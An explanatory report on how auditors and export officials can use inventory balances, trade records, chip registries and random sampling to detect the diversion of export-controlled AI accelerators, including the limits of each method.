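# Detecting diversion of AI accelerators from recorded inventory: what unexplained shortfalls can and cannot establish

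## What an inventory shortfall is

An inventory shortfall is the amount by which a physical count falls below the number in the records for the same place and date. Retailers constantly find small shortfalls and write most of them off. A shortfall can matter more for AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, because governments restrict who may have them. A missing chip may have gone to a prohibited buyer, but it may also be in a repair depot. Comparing the records with the count shows how many chips are missing, but not where they went.

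### The chips and their route to a data centre

An accelerator (also called an AI chip or GPU) usually reaches its buyer inside a server, a computer that in the most common design of recent years holds eight accelerators. Data-centre operators mount servers in racks, tall metal frames with power, cooling and network cables, and Nvidia, the leading designer, now also sells whole racks with 72 accelerators. The unit of counting matters because an invoice for 100 eight-chip servers covers 800 chips. The count should also include chips that are plainly idle, such as those stacked on a table without the infrastructure that, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), chips need to operate.

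Servers and accelerators carry serial numbers, which let an auditor ask for one particular chip instead of any chip of the right type. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that arms inspectors value such identifiers because a number that is hard to copy makes a substitute for a removed item less convincing. The United States and the Soviet Union used serial numbers for missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses them for fuel assemblies.

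Most Nvidia chips start at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes and packages them. They may then be tested several times and shipped more than once before they reach a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes customers buying directly from the designer, from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, or through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to resellers, mostly small firms, in many countries.

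Each handover should produce a purchase order, an invoice, a waybill or bill of lading, and a warehouse receiving report. An auditor could in principle use these records to follow every chip, but Avellar and Grunewald think this is infeasible across so many firms and jurisdictions, and propose tracing a random sample instead. Under US law, after they sell a chip, the designer and the server builder are responsible for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods, although they must inquire if they see warning signs.

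Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed to this complexity when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but placed the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" and denied that the company had knowingly diverted anything. He has an obvious interest in that account, but it fits the structure of the trade, where the designer's sales records may end several owners before the data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which would give each firm a reason to record when it passed the chip on.

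### Why a chip's location matters

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. Because the rules depend largely on destination, a chip lawful in one country may need a licence to enter another. Until November 2026 the licence requirement covered about 40 countries, and applied worldwide to companies headquartered in China and certain other states, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Singaporean company without a parent in one of those states could buy advanced chips without a licence, and a smuggler could then try to move them to a restricted country. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends the requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for certain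 US-related parties.

A chip in China may have been exported legally. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. Data from a House committee show that nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips were approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. An investigator who finds an accelerator in Shanghai therefore still has to determine which model it is, when it arrived and under what licence.

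Diversion includes movement to an unauthorised user or use as well as to an unauthorised place, but an inventory count gives direct evidence only about place. Before the November rule, US controls governed where a chip went and not who logged in to it. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* quotes an investor who gave the example of processors that sit lawfully in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen uses them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with Chinese and certain other parents. That is roughly 760 H100s, Nvidia accelerators from 2022 rated at about 15,800 units each. A site could exceed that limit without a single chip missing from its inventory.

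Export officers would want such counts, and a chip owner's auditor needs them to confirm that the company still has what it paid for. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit outside auditors to check exports on its behalf, though no such system exists yet. Inspectors under a future AI treaty would also need counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft under which national authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip and server makers, compare them with the computing clusters that owners have declared, and send inspectors into facilities.

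### The balance

All of these people would start from the same sum:

**book inventory = opening stock + receipts − shipments − documented retirements**

Opening stock is the number of chips at the start of the period, ideally taken from an earlier count. Receipts are the chips that arrived during the period, and shipments are the chips that were sent elsewhere. Documented retirements are chips that the operator scrapped and has records for.

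If a data centre begins the year with 10,000 accelerators, receives 4,000, ships 1,500 to another site and scraps 60, its book inventory is 10,000 + 4,000 − 1,500 − 60 = 12,440. If inspectors then count 12,190, the shortfall is 250 accelerators, or 2.0% of the book inventory.

An error in any term changes the result by the same amount. The shortfall is 250 chips whether a clerk entered a delivery of 250 twice or someone shipped 250 to a buyer who isn't allowed to have them, and the subtraction can't show which happened.

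The figure is also a net one. Suppose the inspectors compare serial numbers and find that 400 chips on the list are absent, while 150 chips in the racks are on no list. The totals still differ by 250, because

**book inventory − physical inventory = recorded chips that are absent − unrecorded chips that are present**

The shortfall in the total count can understate how many recorded chips are missing. If 250 recorded chips are missing and 250 unrecorded chips are in their places, the totals match and the shortfall is zero.

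Someone who wants to remove chips without creating a shortfall can also falsify the book. If the operator recorded 60 accelerators as scrap but sold them, both the book and the count fall by 60 and no shortfall appears. Baker considers this method in a hypothetical scheme for verifying AI chips, using the example of an owner who falsely reports that chips have been melted. His countermeasures are to have inspectors watch the destruction and to record it with surveillance equipment.

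The shortfall also depends on whose records supply the receipts. Chips that disappear on the way to a site will not be in its receiving log, so their loss leaves no shortfall there, but the exporter's shipping records will list them. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these give cumulative shipments, not current stock. BIS therefore has something close to the receipts but may lack every later term in the balance.

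The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs either. Avellar and Grunewald cite one group that had to keep them, the Data Center Validated End Users, which also reported to BIS twice a year. The November rule abolished that authorisation, according to Holland & Knight. BIS can still attach conditions to an export, but an inspector cannot assume that a running inventory will exist.

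### Counting items and measuring material

The balance comes from ordinary stock-keeping, and nuclear inspectors use a version of it. Their task is harder in one respect, because they can't count plutonium in solution. They have to estimate the quantity from volume and concentration, and two honest measurements will differ. The gap between recorded and measured material, called material unaccounted for (MUF), therefore includes measurement error as well as any real loss. Auditors can count accelerators, so in this respect their work is closer to the missile inspections that Baker describes, where much of the work was looking, counting and checking sizes with a tape measure.

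A chip count can be uncertain, mostly because the records may be wrong, the objects counted may not be the recorded chips, or the search may have missed some locations. Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure ownership, so a book inventory may give an exact number that is false.

Identity is a problem because a correctly labelled machine may not be the one on record. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with ties to Super Micro over an alleged conspiracy to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to replace machines that were already gone. If the allegation is true, an inspector who only counted servers would have found no shortfall.

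Coverage concerns chips that inspectors never see. Baker's scheme allows for accelerators in rooms that supposedly hold none, in secret rooms, and in transit from an uninspected area to one already inspected. An honest site can produce the same gap if the count leaves out a storeroom. Inspectors can calculate the margin of error for a plutonium measurement from their instruments, but they can't do this for a forged invoice or a missed room, and counting the same racks again doesn't reduce the error that either one causes.

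### Shortfall, surplus and national gap

People use "missing chips" for findings based on different comparisons. A shortfall at a site means the records list more chips than inspectors found. A surplus means inspectors found chips that no record for the site accounts for. A national gap is the difference between an estimate of all the chips in a country and the total that the country or its companies declare. Each can be a sign of diversion, a permitted transfer that nobody recorded, or unreported production, meaning chips that were made but never entered in the declared records.

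| Finding | Diversion | Authorised but unrecorded transfer | Unreported production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall at a site | Could reveal it, if the book listed the chips | Could reveal it at the sending site | Cannot reveal it |
| Surplus at a site | Could reveal it at the receiving site | Could reveal it at the receiving site | Could reveal it, if no earlier record lists the chips |
| Estimated national total above the declared total | Could reveal it, if the declaration omits the diverted chips | Could reveal it, if the declaration omits the moved chips | Could reveal it, if the estimate does not rest on declared output alone |

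If the operator sent the 250 absent chips to a second approved data centre and nobody updated the ledger, the first site has a shortfall of 250, the second has a surplus of 250, and the company as a whole has lost nothing. If someone sold the chips to a prohibited buyer, the first site has the same shortfall, but the matching surplus is in a building that the auditor may not know about or have any right to enter.

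Occasionally the hardware's destination is discovered before a shortfall is. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that 22 Dell servers sold to the Singaporean firm Aperia had ended up with a company in Shanghai, and said it had checked their serial numbers with a source familiar with the sale; Aperia denies wrongdoing, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. This kind of evidence shows where hardware went, which a shortfall cannot show.

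A national gap is harder to tie to particular chips, as a worldwide tally shows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

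Epoch could not connect those 4.5 million chips to a named company from the information it had, but they should not be called missing, because no ledger had placed them at a site where an inspector then failed to find them. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location is often unclear, since Epoch had identified facilities that house only 15% of the world total. The 20.2 million figure is also an estimate, and if it were 5% too high, about a million of the untraced chips would not exist. A site count does not have this problem, because it starts from a list of particular chips rather than a model of the market.

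A site balance cannot detect unreported production. If a factory makes 5,000 accelerators off the books and sends them to an undeclared building, the opening stock, receipts, shipments and retirements at every declared site stay the same. Inspectors find every chip on their lists, and the shortfall is zero because the extra chips never entered the records. Baker reports that IAEA safeguards focused on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. To find unreported chips, inspectors would need a balance that begins in the factory, with materials and machine output, before the chips have serial numbers.

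## Establishing how many chips should be there

No single document gives a data centre's book inventory, so an auditor has to build it from records that companies and governments made for other purposes, such as billing customers, charging duty or securing loans. These records use different units and dates, and most count the chips that moved during a period, not the chips on site at the end of it.

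### The records and their blind spots

| Record | What it counts | Who can see it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment list of the chip designer or server maker | Units sent to the first buyer, often by serial number | The seller, and anyone it chooses or has to tell | Later resales |
| Export licences and filings | Quantities that a company may ship, and quantities that it declares it has shipped | US agencies | Later moves, scrapped chips, false declarations |
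| Customs and trade data | Goods crossing a border, often by value | Customs agencies, and in some countries anyone who buys the data | Domestic sales, smuggled goods, often the chip model |
| Owner's asset register | Machines at each site | The owner and its auditors | Whatever the owner leaves out or forgets to remove |
| Loan documents | Machines that a lender financed or holds as security | Borrower and lender | Machines the owner bought with its own cash, and moves after signing |
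| Tax records | Purchase cost and remaining accounting value | The owner and the tax authority | Usually the number of chips and where they are |

A seller's shipment list is usually the best place to start, because it can connect a serial number to a buyer. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, used its records this way after an Nvidia rack with 72 restricted chips turned up in Shanghai. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), a Gigabyte spokesperson said on 30 November 2026 that the company had traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer, which had received the rack as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Its records ended with that customer, so it had to ask the customer what happened next.

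Sales revenue by country is a poor substitute for a shipment list. International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced* reports that in November 2025 Nvidia switched from classifying revenue by customers' billing addresses to classifying it by where customers are headquartered. The change added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings attributable to customers headquartered in China, although no chips had moved. Nvidia cautions that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all differ.

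Export filings are closer to what an auditor needs. An exporter or its freight forwarder files the details of a shipment before the goods leave the United States. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can read these filings, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the government keeps them from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. An outside auditor would need BIS to share them. The filings cover goods that leave the United States, so a server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia may not appear in them.

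A licence is weaker evidence than a filing, because a company may ship less than its licence allows. Some licences, however, require the seller to keep running totals. Under the January 2026 policy for certain chips bound for China (Federal Register, 2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. A seller needs totals by destination to show that it has met this condition, but those totals don't show which building any chip is in.

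Avellar and Grunewald would check whether a declared shipment took place by matching the licence application against the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving report. To make all of these agree, a smuggler would have to forge or corrupt the records of several firms. BIS has the authority to make such comparisons, but the two researchers could not establish how systematically it does so.

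Investigators can sometimes get customs data without the owner's help, but the descriptions are often unreliable. In October 2026 Malaysian officials seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur airport. The shipper had allegedly declared them as electronic components, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, so a search of the declarations for AI servers would have missed them. Even an accurate description can be too general to show which chips were shipped. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026) reports that the research firm WireScreen found records of a Chinese reseller sending semiconductors and servers to Russia. WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips because the records did not identify who made the processors.

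Of these records, only the owner's asset register is meant to show current stock. For an on-site inspection, Avellar and Grunewald would have the company supply an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. The register's weakness is that the company under inspection writes it.

Loan and tax documents are useful partly because the same company wrote them for a different reader. A company hiding diverted chips wants an export officer to see as few of them as possible, but when it borrows, it generally wants to show the lender plenty of equipment. In the Gigabyte case, The Rakyat Post reports that financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility. Tax records are better for checking total spending than for counting machines, because an accountant may have written a server down to zero while it is still running, or may still be listing one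 that was scrapped last year.

### What C4ADS found in trade records

C4ADS (2026) tried to find restricted chips from such documents alone. C4ADS is an American nonprofit that, according to Tom's Hardware, gets most of its funding from the US government. Its September 2026 study combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. The researchers searched for explicit mentions of restricted Nvidia chips and traced the buyers and shippers. They did not compare a book inventory with a count.

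C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (July 2026) identifies at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), in Chinese procurement records from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. The buyers were universities and research institutions, which often included the chips in large orders for many products. The sellers were often regional firms with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

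The fact sheet's examples show how uneven such records are. One contract lists four A100 chips for a state-owned institute, which is easy to count, but another lists a single "lot" of networking, storage and server equipment for a Peking University medical centre. A third document is a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded. These documents record only intended or agreed purchases, so an auditor would need a receiving report to enter the equipment as stock.

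C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors in the trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. (Tom's Hardware gives the period as 2022 to 2025.) Some of the chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing facilities that provide a plausible reason for sending them there. Some of these then went on to Hong Kong, where one importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If that day's trade is part of the $13.4 million, it was about two-thirds of the total, and the other shipments were mostly small.

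Tom's Hardware adds that some high-value entries had no figure for weight, freight or insurance, and that their declared values were suspiciously round. Either false paperwork or careless data entry would explain this, and the trade data alone isn't enough to tell which.

The third part of the study concerns the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company to which press reports attribute $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports.

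C4ADS says that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, and a rough calculation supports this. The universities paid about $30,000 per chip on average, and at that price $13.4 million would buy about 440 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) tallied indictments and investigative reporting and found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100) by the end of 2025. The C4ADS study is therefore much better evidence that certain routes exist than of how many chips move through them. Reading more procurement documents would not easily close the gap, since an earlier C4ADS investigation with The New York Times had already covered more than 100,000 of them.

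### How ordinary records create false gaps

Suppose an auditor has a total in dollars and wants a number of chips. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. The charges are unproven, but the figure makes a good example. The conversion is

**chips = (total value ÷ price per server) × chips per server**

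Outlook India's account of the indictment includes one shipment of 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized were worth about $12.1 million, or $403,000 each. TechRadar cites a Reuters report from April 2026 that a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost about $1 million on China's grey market. If every server holds eight chips, the same $300 million gives three very different answers:

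| Price used | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| $281,000, from the indictment | about 1,066 | about 8,500 |
| $403,000, from the Malaysian seizure | about 744 | about 5,950 |
| $1 million, from the grey market | 300 | 2,400 |

The indictment's price is the most relevant of the three, but it comes from one shipment, and other shipments may have contained different models. If the auditor records 8,500 chips as the expected number and the servers actually cost $403,000 each, a perfect count will find about 5,950 chips, creating a false shortfall of roughly 2,600. If the servers held four chips each, every figure in the last column would halve. An auditor who has only a dollar total should report the expected number as a range and ask for invoices that give the model and quantity before treating any gap as missing hardware.

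Mistakes about units can be just as large. A clerk who enters those 30 seized servers as 30 accelerators has left out 210 chips, which will later look like a surplus. Adding H100-equivalents to ordinary chip counts creates an apparent shortfall instead. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) rates an H100 at 15,832 units of total processing performance and a rack of 72 B300 chips at 3,888,000. By that measure the rack equals about 246 H100s. If an analyst enters 246 in the book, an inspector who counts all 72 chips will find 174 apparently missing.

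Chips in transit can look like a shortfall because a seller usually records a chip when it leaves and a data centre records it when it arrives. Suppose 2,000 chips leave Taiwan on 20 December and reach Malaysia on 8 January. An inventory based on the seller's records would place them at the Malaysian site on 31 December, when a count would find none of them. The delay can last weeks. When BIS changed its rules in November 2026, it gave shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old terms, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The auditor can correct for this by listing chips in transit separately and checking that they arrive.

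Re-exports can cause chips to be counted twice. If 1,000 chips go from Taiwan to Vietnam for testing and then to Malaysia, Taiwan's and Vietnam's export records add up to 2,000. An analyst who expects to find 2,000 chips will be 1,000 short, even though all 1,000 reached Malaysia. An analyst who counts Vietnam's imports but overlooks its exports will wrongly record the chips as still in Vietnam. Matching serial numbers would prevent both errors, but trade data seldom include them.

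Resale is harder to correct, because the person who keeps the inventory record may never have been told about the sale. If a Malaysian company buys 800 chips and lawfully sells 300 to a neighbouring company, the manufacturer's list still shows 800 at the first company, but a visiting inspector will find 500. A recount won't help, because the 300 chips are no longer there. The inspector needs to see the sale contract and then check the neighbour's racks.

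### What US rules require companies to record

Inventory logs like those that Data Center Validated End Users had to keep would prevent many of these errors. BIS created the authorisation for these users in October 2024 to let preapproved facilities obtain advanced chips more quickly. It promised to thoroughly review applicants, who might have to give details of their customers and security (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggested that BIS could extend the logging duty to companies that only have to follow the general record-keeping rule (15 C.F.R. § 762.2(a)).

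BIS abolished the data-centre authorisation in its rule of 19 November 2026, although The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the general Validated End User programme remains in place.

The same rule does create new records of movement, because its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries covers transfers within each country as well as shipments to it. Holland & Knight adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. The control on domestic transfers matters for a book inventory because a sale of chips from one Malaysian company to another now generally needs a licence, and BIS should learn from the application about a change of owner that it might not have heard of before.

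The five-country requirement does not apply when the final recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter files a report for each month by the first business day of the next. According to The National Law Review, each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its control classification and performance, the quantity, and the transaction date. The Review's list does not include serial numbers.

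BIS could add up these reports and find that a US-owned data centre in Malaysia had received, say, 5,000 chips since November. It could not calculate the site's book inventory, because the reports would not show how many chips the site had before the rule or how many the operator had since scrapped. Without serial numbers, an inspector also couldn't tell whether the 5,000 chips in the racks were the ones reported. Smugglers, moreover, have no reason to apply for a licence or file an honest report.

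Exporters must also gather information about who rents computing capacity from a foreign data centre. This can help establish whether a use is lawful, but not how many chips should be there. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the reporting requirements could still change.

Host governments may eventually provide some of the missing data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The import figures would supply the receipts in the balance, and the power figures would give a rough check on whether a site could be running as many chips as it claims.

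### Chip registries and chains of custody

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. If it also recorded locations and retirements, a site's book inventory on a given day would be the list of serial numbers registered there. This would avoid converting dollar totals to chip counts, and a chip that crossed three borders would still have one entry. If owners had to register each sale, the 300 resold chips in the earlier example would appear under the neighbour's name. BIS could also check the registry against other reports for contradictions, such as two companies claiming the same chip.

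A chain-of-custody check would test the paperwork behind such entries by tracing a random sample of chips through their documents. If an entry records that a chip moved from Singapore to Thailand in March, there should be a carrier that took it and a warehouse that received it. The check is modeled on the certification of sustainable commodities, which requires every firm that handles a product to meet the scheme's standards.

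The two researchers nevertheless rate documentation checks as low in effectiveness. They think these checks alone would work only against people of low to moderate sophistication, since more sophisticated people could forge the documents. A registry has a similar weakness. It would record a false sale if both parties reported it, and it could not show that a label was still on the right chip.

Cost is one objection. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. A database of serial numbers is probably affordable, but checking that its entries are true would cost far more, because there are about 20 million frontier AI chips in the world, by Epoch AI's estimate.

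Companies could also object on grounds of confidentiality, because a complete registry would reveal each designer's customers and the size of each customer's stock, which competitors would like to know. If it included locations, thieves and saboteurs could use it to find the chips. Even governments that host the chips lack this information now. On 30 November, the Malaysian trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its buyers in Malaysia and share its customer checks. Letting an auditor see only the entries for the site under inspection would partly address these concerns. Avellar and Grunewald suggest something similar for export filings, in which BIS would share the relevant data with accredited auditors through a secure platform.

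The objection about foreign re-exporters is the most serious, because much of the uncertainty in a book inventory begins after the first foreign sale. Avellar and Grunewald concede that a registry covering re-exports would need resellers and governments to cooperate, which may not be feasible everywhere. Singapore has said that it does not enforce unilateral US export controls, although it prosecutes fraud and breaches of its own laws. Malaysia has told data-centre operators to follow the November rule, but The Rakyat Post reports that the Malaysian government admits it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports of chips.

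US law applies to foreign resellers, and BIS can impose civil penalties on them without another government's consent, but criminal cases need an arrest and usually extradition. A reseller who sends chips to a prohibited buyer is unlikely to register the sale, so the registry would still list that reseller, or an earlier owner, as the holder. Making the last recorded holder responsible, as proposed, would do little against a shell company that closes before an inspector arrives.

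## Counting the chips that are there

An auditor with a list of the chips that should be at a site can look for all of them (a full census) or for a random sample. The choice mostly depends on labour. If an inspector needs two minutes to find a machine, open it and read one chip's serial number, checking 50,000 chips takes about 1,670 hours of work, or 21 working days for a team of ten. Checking a sample of 300 takes ten hours.

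A census takes more work than a sample, but it identifies every absent chip, so investigators can ask about each one. It also shows any surplus if inspectors record machines that are on no list. An operator will replace failed chips and receive new ones during a month-long census, so the inspectors have to keep correcting the list. A sample usually identifies a few absent chips by serial number and gives a rough estimate of how many others there are. It usually makes sense to start with a sample and go on to a census if any chips are absent.

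### Drawing the sample

A sample is random if every chip on the list has the same chance of selection. People are bad at choosing randomly, and an inspector who chooses racks by hand will tend to pick those near the door, so a computer should draw the serial numbers from the book inventory. An inspector who picks chips from the racks can never select a missing one, because it isn't there. Picking from the racks can reveal a surplus, since the inspector can check whether each chip appears in any record.

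The company should hand over its list before the auditor draws the numbers, and its staff should learn as late as possible which chips the auditor chose. Otherwise they could make sure those chips are present.

If staff say that a selected chip is away for repair, the auditor should count it as absent until someone produces it or the repair depot confirms that it has it. Replacing such chips with others would remove missing chips from the sample, and the calculation below would no longer hold.

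### The chance of finding a missing chip

The detection probability is the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip:

**detection probability = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)**

N is the number of chips on the list, d is how many of them are missing, and n is the number the inspector checks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. So C(N, n) is the number of samples the computer could draw, and C(N − d, n) is the number of those samples that contain only chips that are present. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the inspector misses the shortfall, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of finding it.

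If two of ten recorded chips are missing, an inspector who checks three at random could draw 120 different samples. Of these, 56 include neither missing chip, so the probability of detecting the shortfall is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

For a data centre with 50,000 chips on its list, the same formula gives these results:

| Chips missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance that a 297-chip sample detects it |
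|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 29 | almost 100% |
| 500 | about 297 | 95% |
| 50 | about 2,900 | 26% |
| 5 | about 22,500 | 3% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 0.6% |

When the sample is a small fraction of the site's chips, the formula is close to 1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that 297 checks all do is about 0.99²⁹⁷, or 5%.

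The number of chips an inspector needs to check hardly depends on the size of the site if the missing fraction stays the same. With 1% missing, the inspector needs to check about 289 chips at a site of 5,000 and about 298 at a site of 500,000. This makes sampling attractive for very large data centres, where a census would be hardest. How the diverter chose which chips to take doesn't matter either. Even if they all came from a remote corner that visitors never see, a random draw is as likely to select a chip there as anywhere else.

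Sampling is poor at finding small losses. To have a 95% chance of finding a single missing chip, an inspector must check 95% of the site's inventory, and checking the rest would take little more work.

### Why the unit of sampling matters

A random sample of 297 chips would send the inspector to about 290 different servers. An obvious shortcut is to choose 37 servers from the list and check all eight chips in each, which covers 296 chips with about an eighth as many server visits.

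The shortcut works nearly as well if single chips are missing from servers all over the site, but it works less well if someone removed whole servers. The 50,000 chips fill 6,250 servers, so 500 missing chips amount to about 62 servers, or 1%. The eight chips in each server are then all present or all absent, so checking more than one adds no information. The inspector has made only 37 independent checks, and the detection probability is 1 − 0.99³⁷, or about 31%.

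To get back to a 95% chance of detecting the loss, the inspector would have to look for about 290 servers, though checking one chip in each would be enough. The problem is worse if chips go missing in whole racks of 72. Four racks hold 288 chips, but if seven of the site's roughly 694 racks are gone, a sample of four has about a 4% chance of including at least one missing rack.

An auditor should decide whether a diverter would probably have taken individual chips or whole servers, and report the sample size in that unit. "We checked 296 accelerators" could describe a sample of either. An inspector who reads only the label on the outside of each server has not checked whether its eight chips are still inside.

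The same thing happens with whole sites. Suppose a company has ten data centres with 5,000 chips each, and all 500 missing chips came from one of them. If the auditor spreads 297 checks over the ten sites, the detection probability is about 95%. If the auditor saves on travel by making every check at one randomly chosen site, the probability is about 10%, because nine of the ten sites have no missing chips.

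### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the inspector finds all 297 chips in the sample. If 500 or more chips had been missing, such a sample would have revealed at least one of them at least 95% of the time, so a loss that large is now hard to believe. The probability that fewer than 500 are missing isn't necessarily 95%, though, because it also depends on how likely a large loss was before anyone counted.

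A smaller loss remains quite possible. Six servers hold 48 chips and are worth about $1.7 million at $281,000 per server, the price in the Earthmade indictment. A 297-chip sample would miss their removal about three times in four. If 50 chips stay missing, the chance of detecting at least one of them is 26% with a single sample, but rises to about 70% within a year if an auditor draws a fresh sample of 297 every quarter.

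A sample that finds missing chips gives only a rough estimate of how many are missing in total. If three of the 297 are absent, the best estimate is about 500 missing across the whole site, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 100 to about 1,500. An auditor who wants a physical inventory figure to subtract from the book figure will usually need a much larger sample or a census.

A sample of any size covers only the chips on the list, so it can't find accelerators in an undeclared building. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities. The agency afterwards began to assess each state as a whole, using many kinds of information about its nuclear capabilities.

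### Counting several sites at once

A company that owns several data centres can have a count that matches its books at every site and still be short of chips. Suppose its books list 10,000 accelerators at each of two sites, but it has only 19,500 in total. Inspectors count the first site on Monday and find 10,000. On Tuesday a truck takes 500 of those chips to the second site, which had 9,500, and on Thursday the inspectors find 10,000 there too. They have missed the shortfall because they counted the same 500 chips twice.

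Honest companies can produce the same error when they move equipment for ordinary reasons. A batch that moves between two inspections may appear in both counts, or in neither if it was in transit during both. If it appears in neither, the total will show a shortfall even though no chips were diverted.

The simplest solution is to count all the sites on the same day, stop transfers until the teams have finished, and list separately any chips already in transit. This needs more inspectors at once, which may be the main reason not to do it. If there aren't enough inspectors, they could seal the racks they have counted, or record serial numbers and look for repeats. Comparing serial numbers works only if the numbers are genuine and each chip keeps the same one between counts, so same-day counting matters most when inspectors count only totals or have reason to doubt the labels.

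The same reasoning applies across companies, since one firm could lend chips to another for an inspection. Few auditors could count every chip in a country on one day, but they could ask every owner on the same day to present a few specific chips.

### Four ways to look at a chip

Avellar and Grunewald compare four ways that BIS, or the outside auditors they propose, could check where chips are. They describe the methods' costs in words but give no prices.

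| Method | Their rating of its effectiveness | Cost | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | High, mostly labour | High | Staged equipment |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Lower than a visit, once someone has installed the cameras | Moderate, mainly during installation | Fake or manipulated video |
| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Medium | Lower than a visit, with no fixed cameras to install | Moderate | Fake video, or staging out of the camera's view |
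| Short-notice return request | High | No travel for inspectors, but secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Moderate | Swapped serial numbers, and the need for a central registry |

On-site inspection is the established method. BIS visits foreign buyers to see whether exported goods are where they should be. These visits, called end-use checks, may be scheduled or unannounced. The company sends its records in advance, with the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors look for a random sample of serial numbers and photograph what they find, with the time and location embedded in each picture. Their report lists any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

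Such a visit can be useful even without a good book inventory. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of an inspector who knows only that a company bought a very large number of chips. If the building could not hold that many, the inspector can tell without reading any serial numbers that something is probably wrong.

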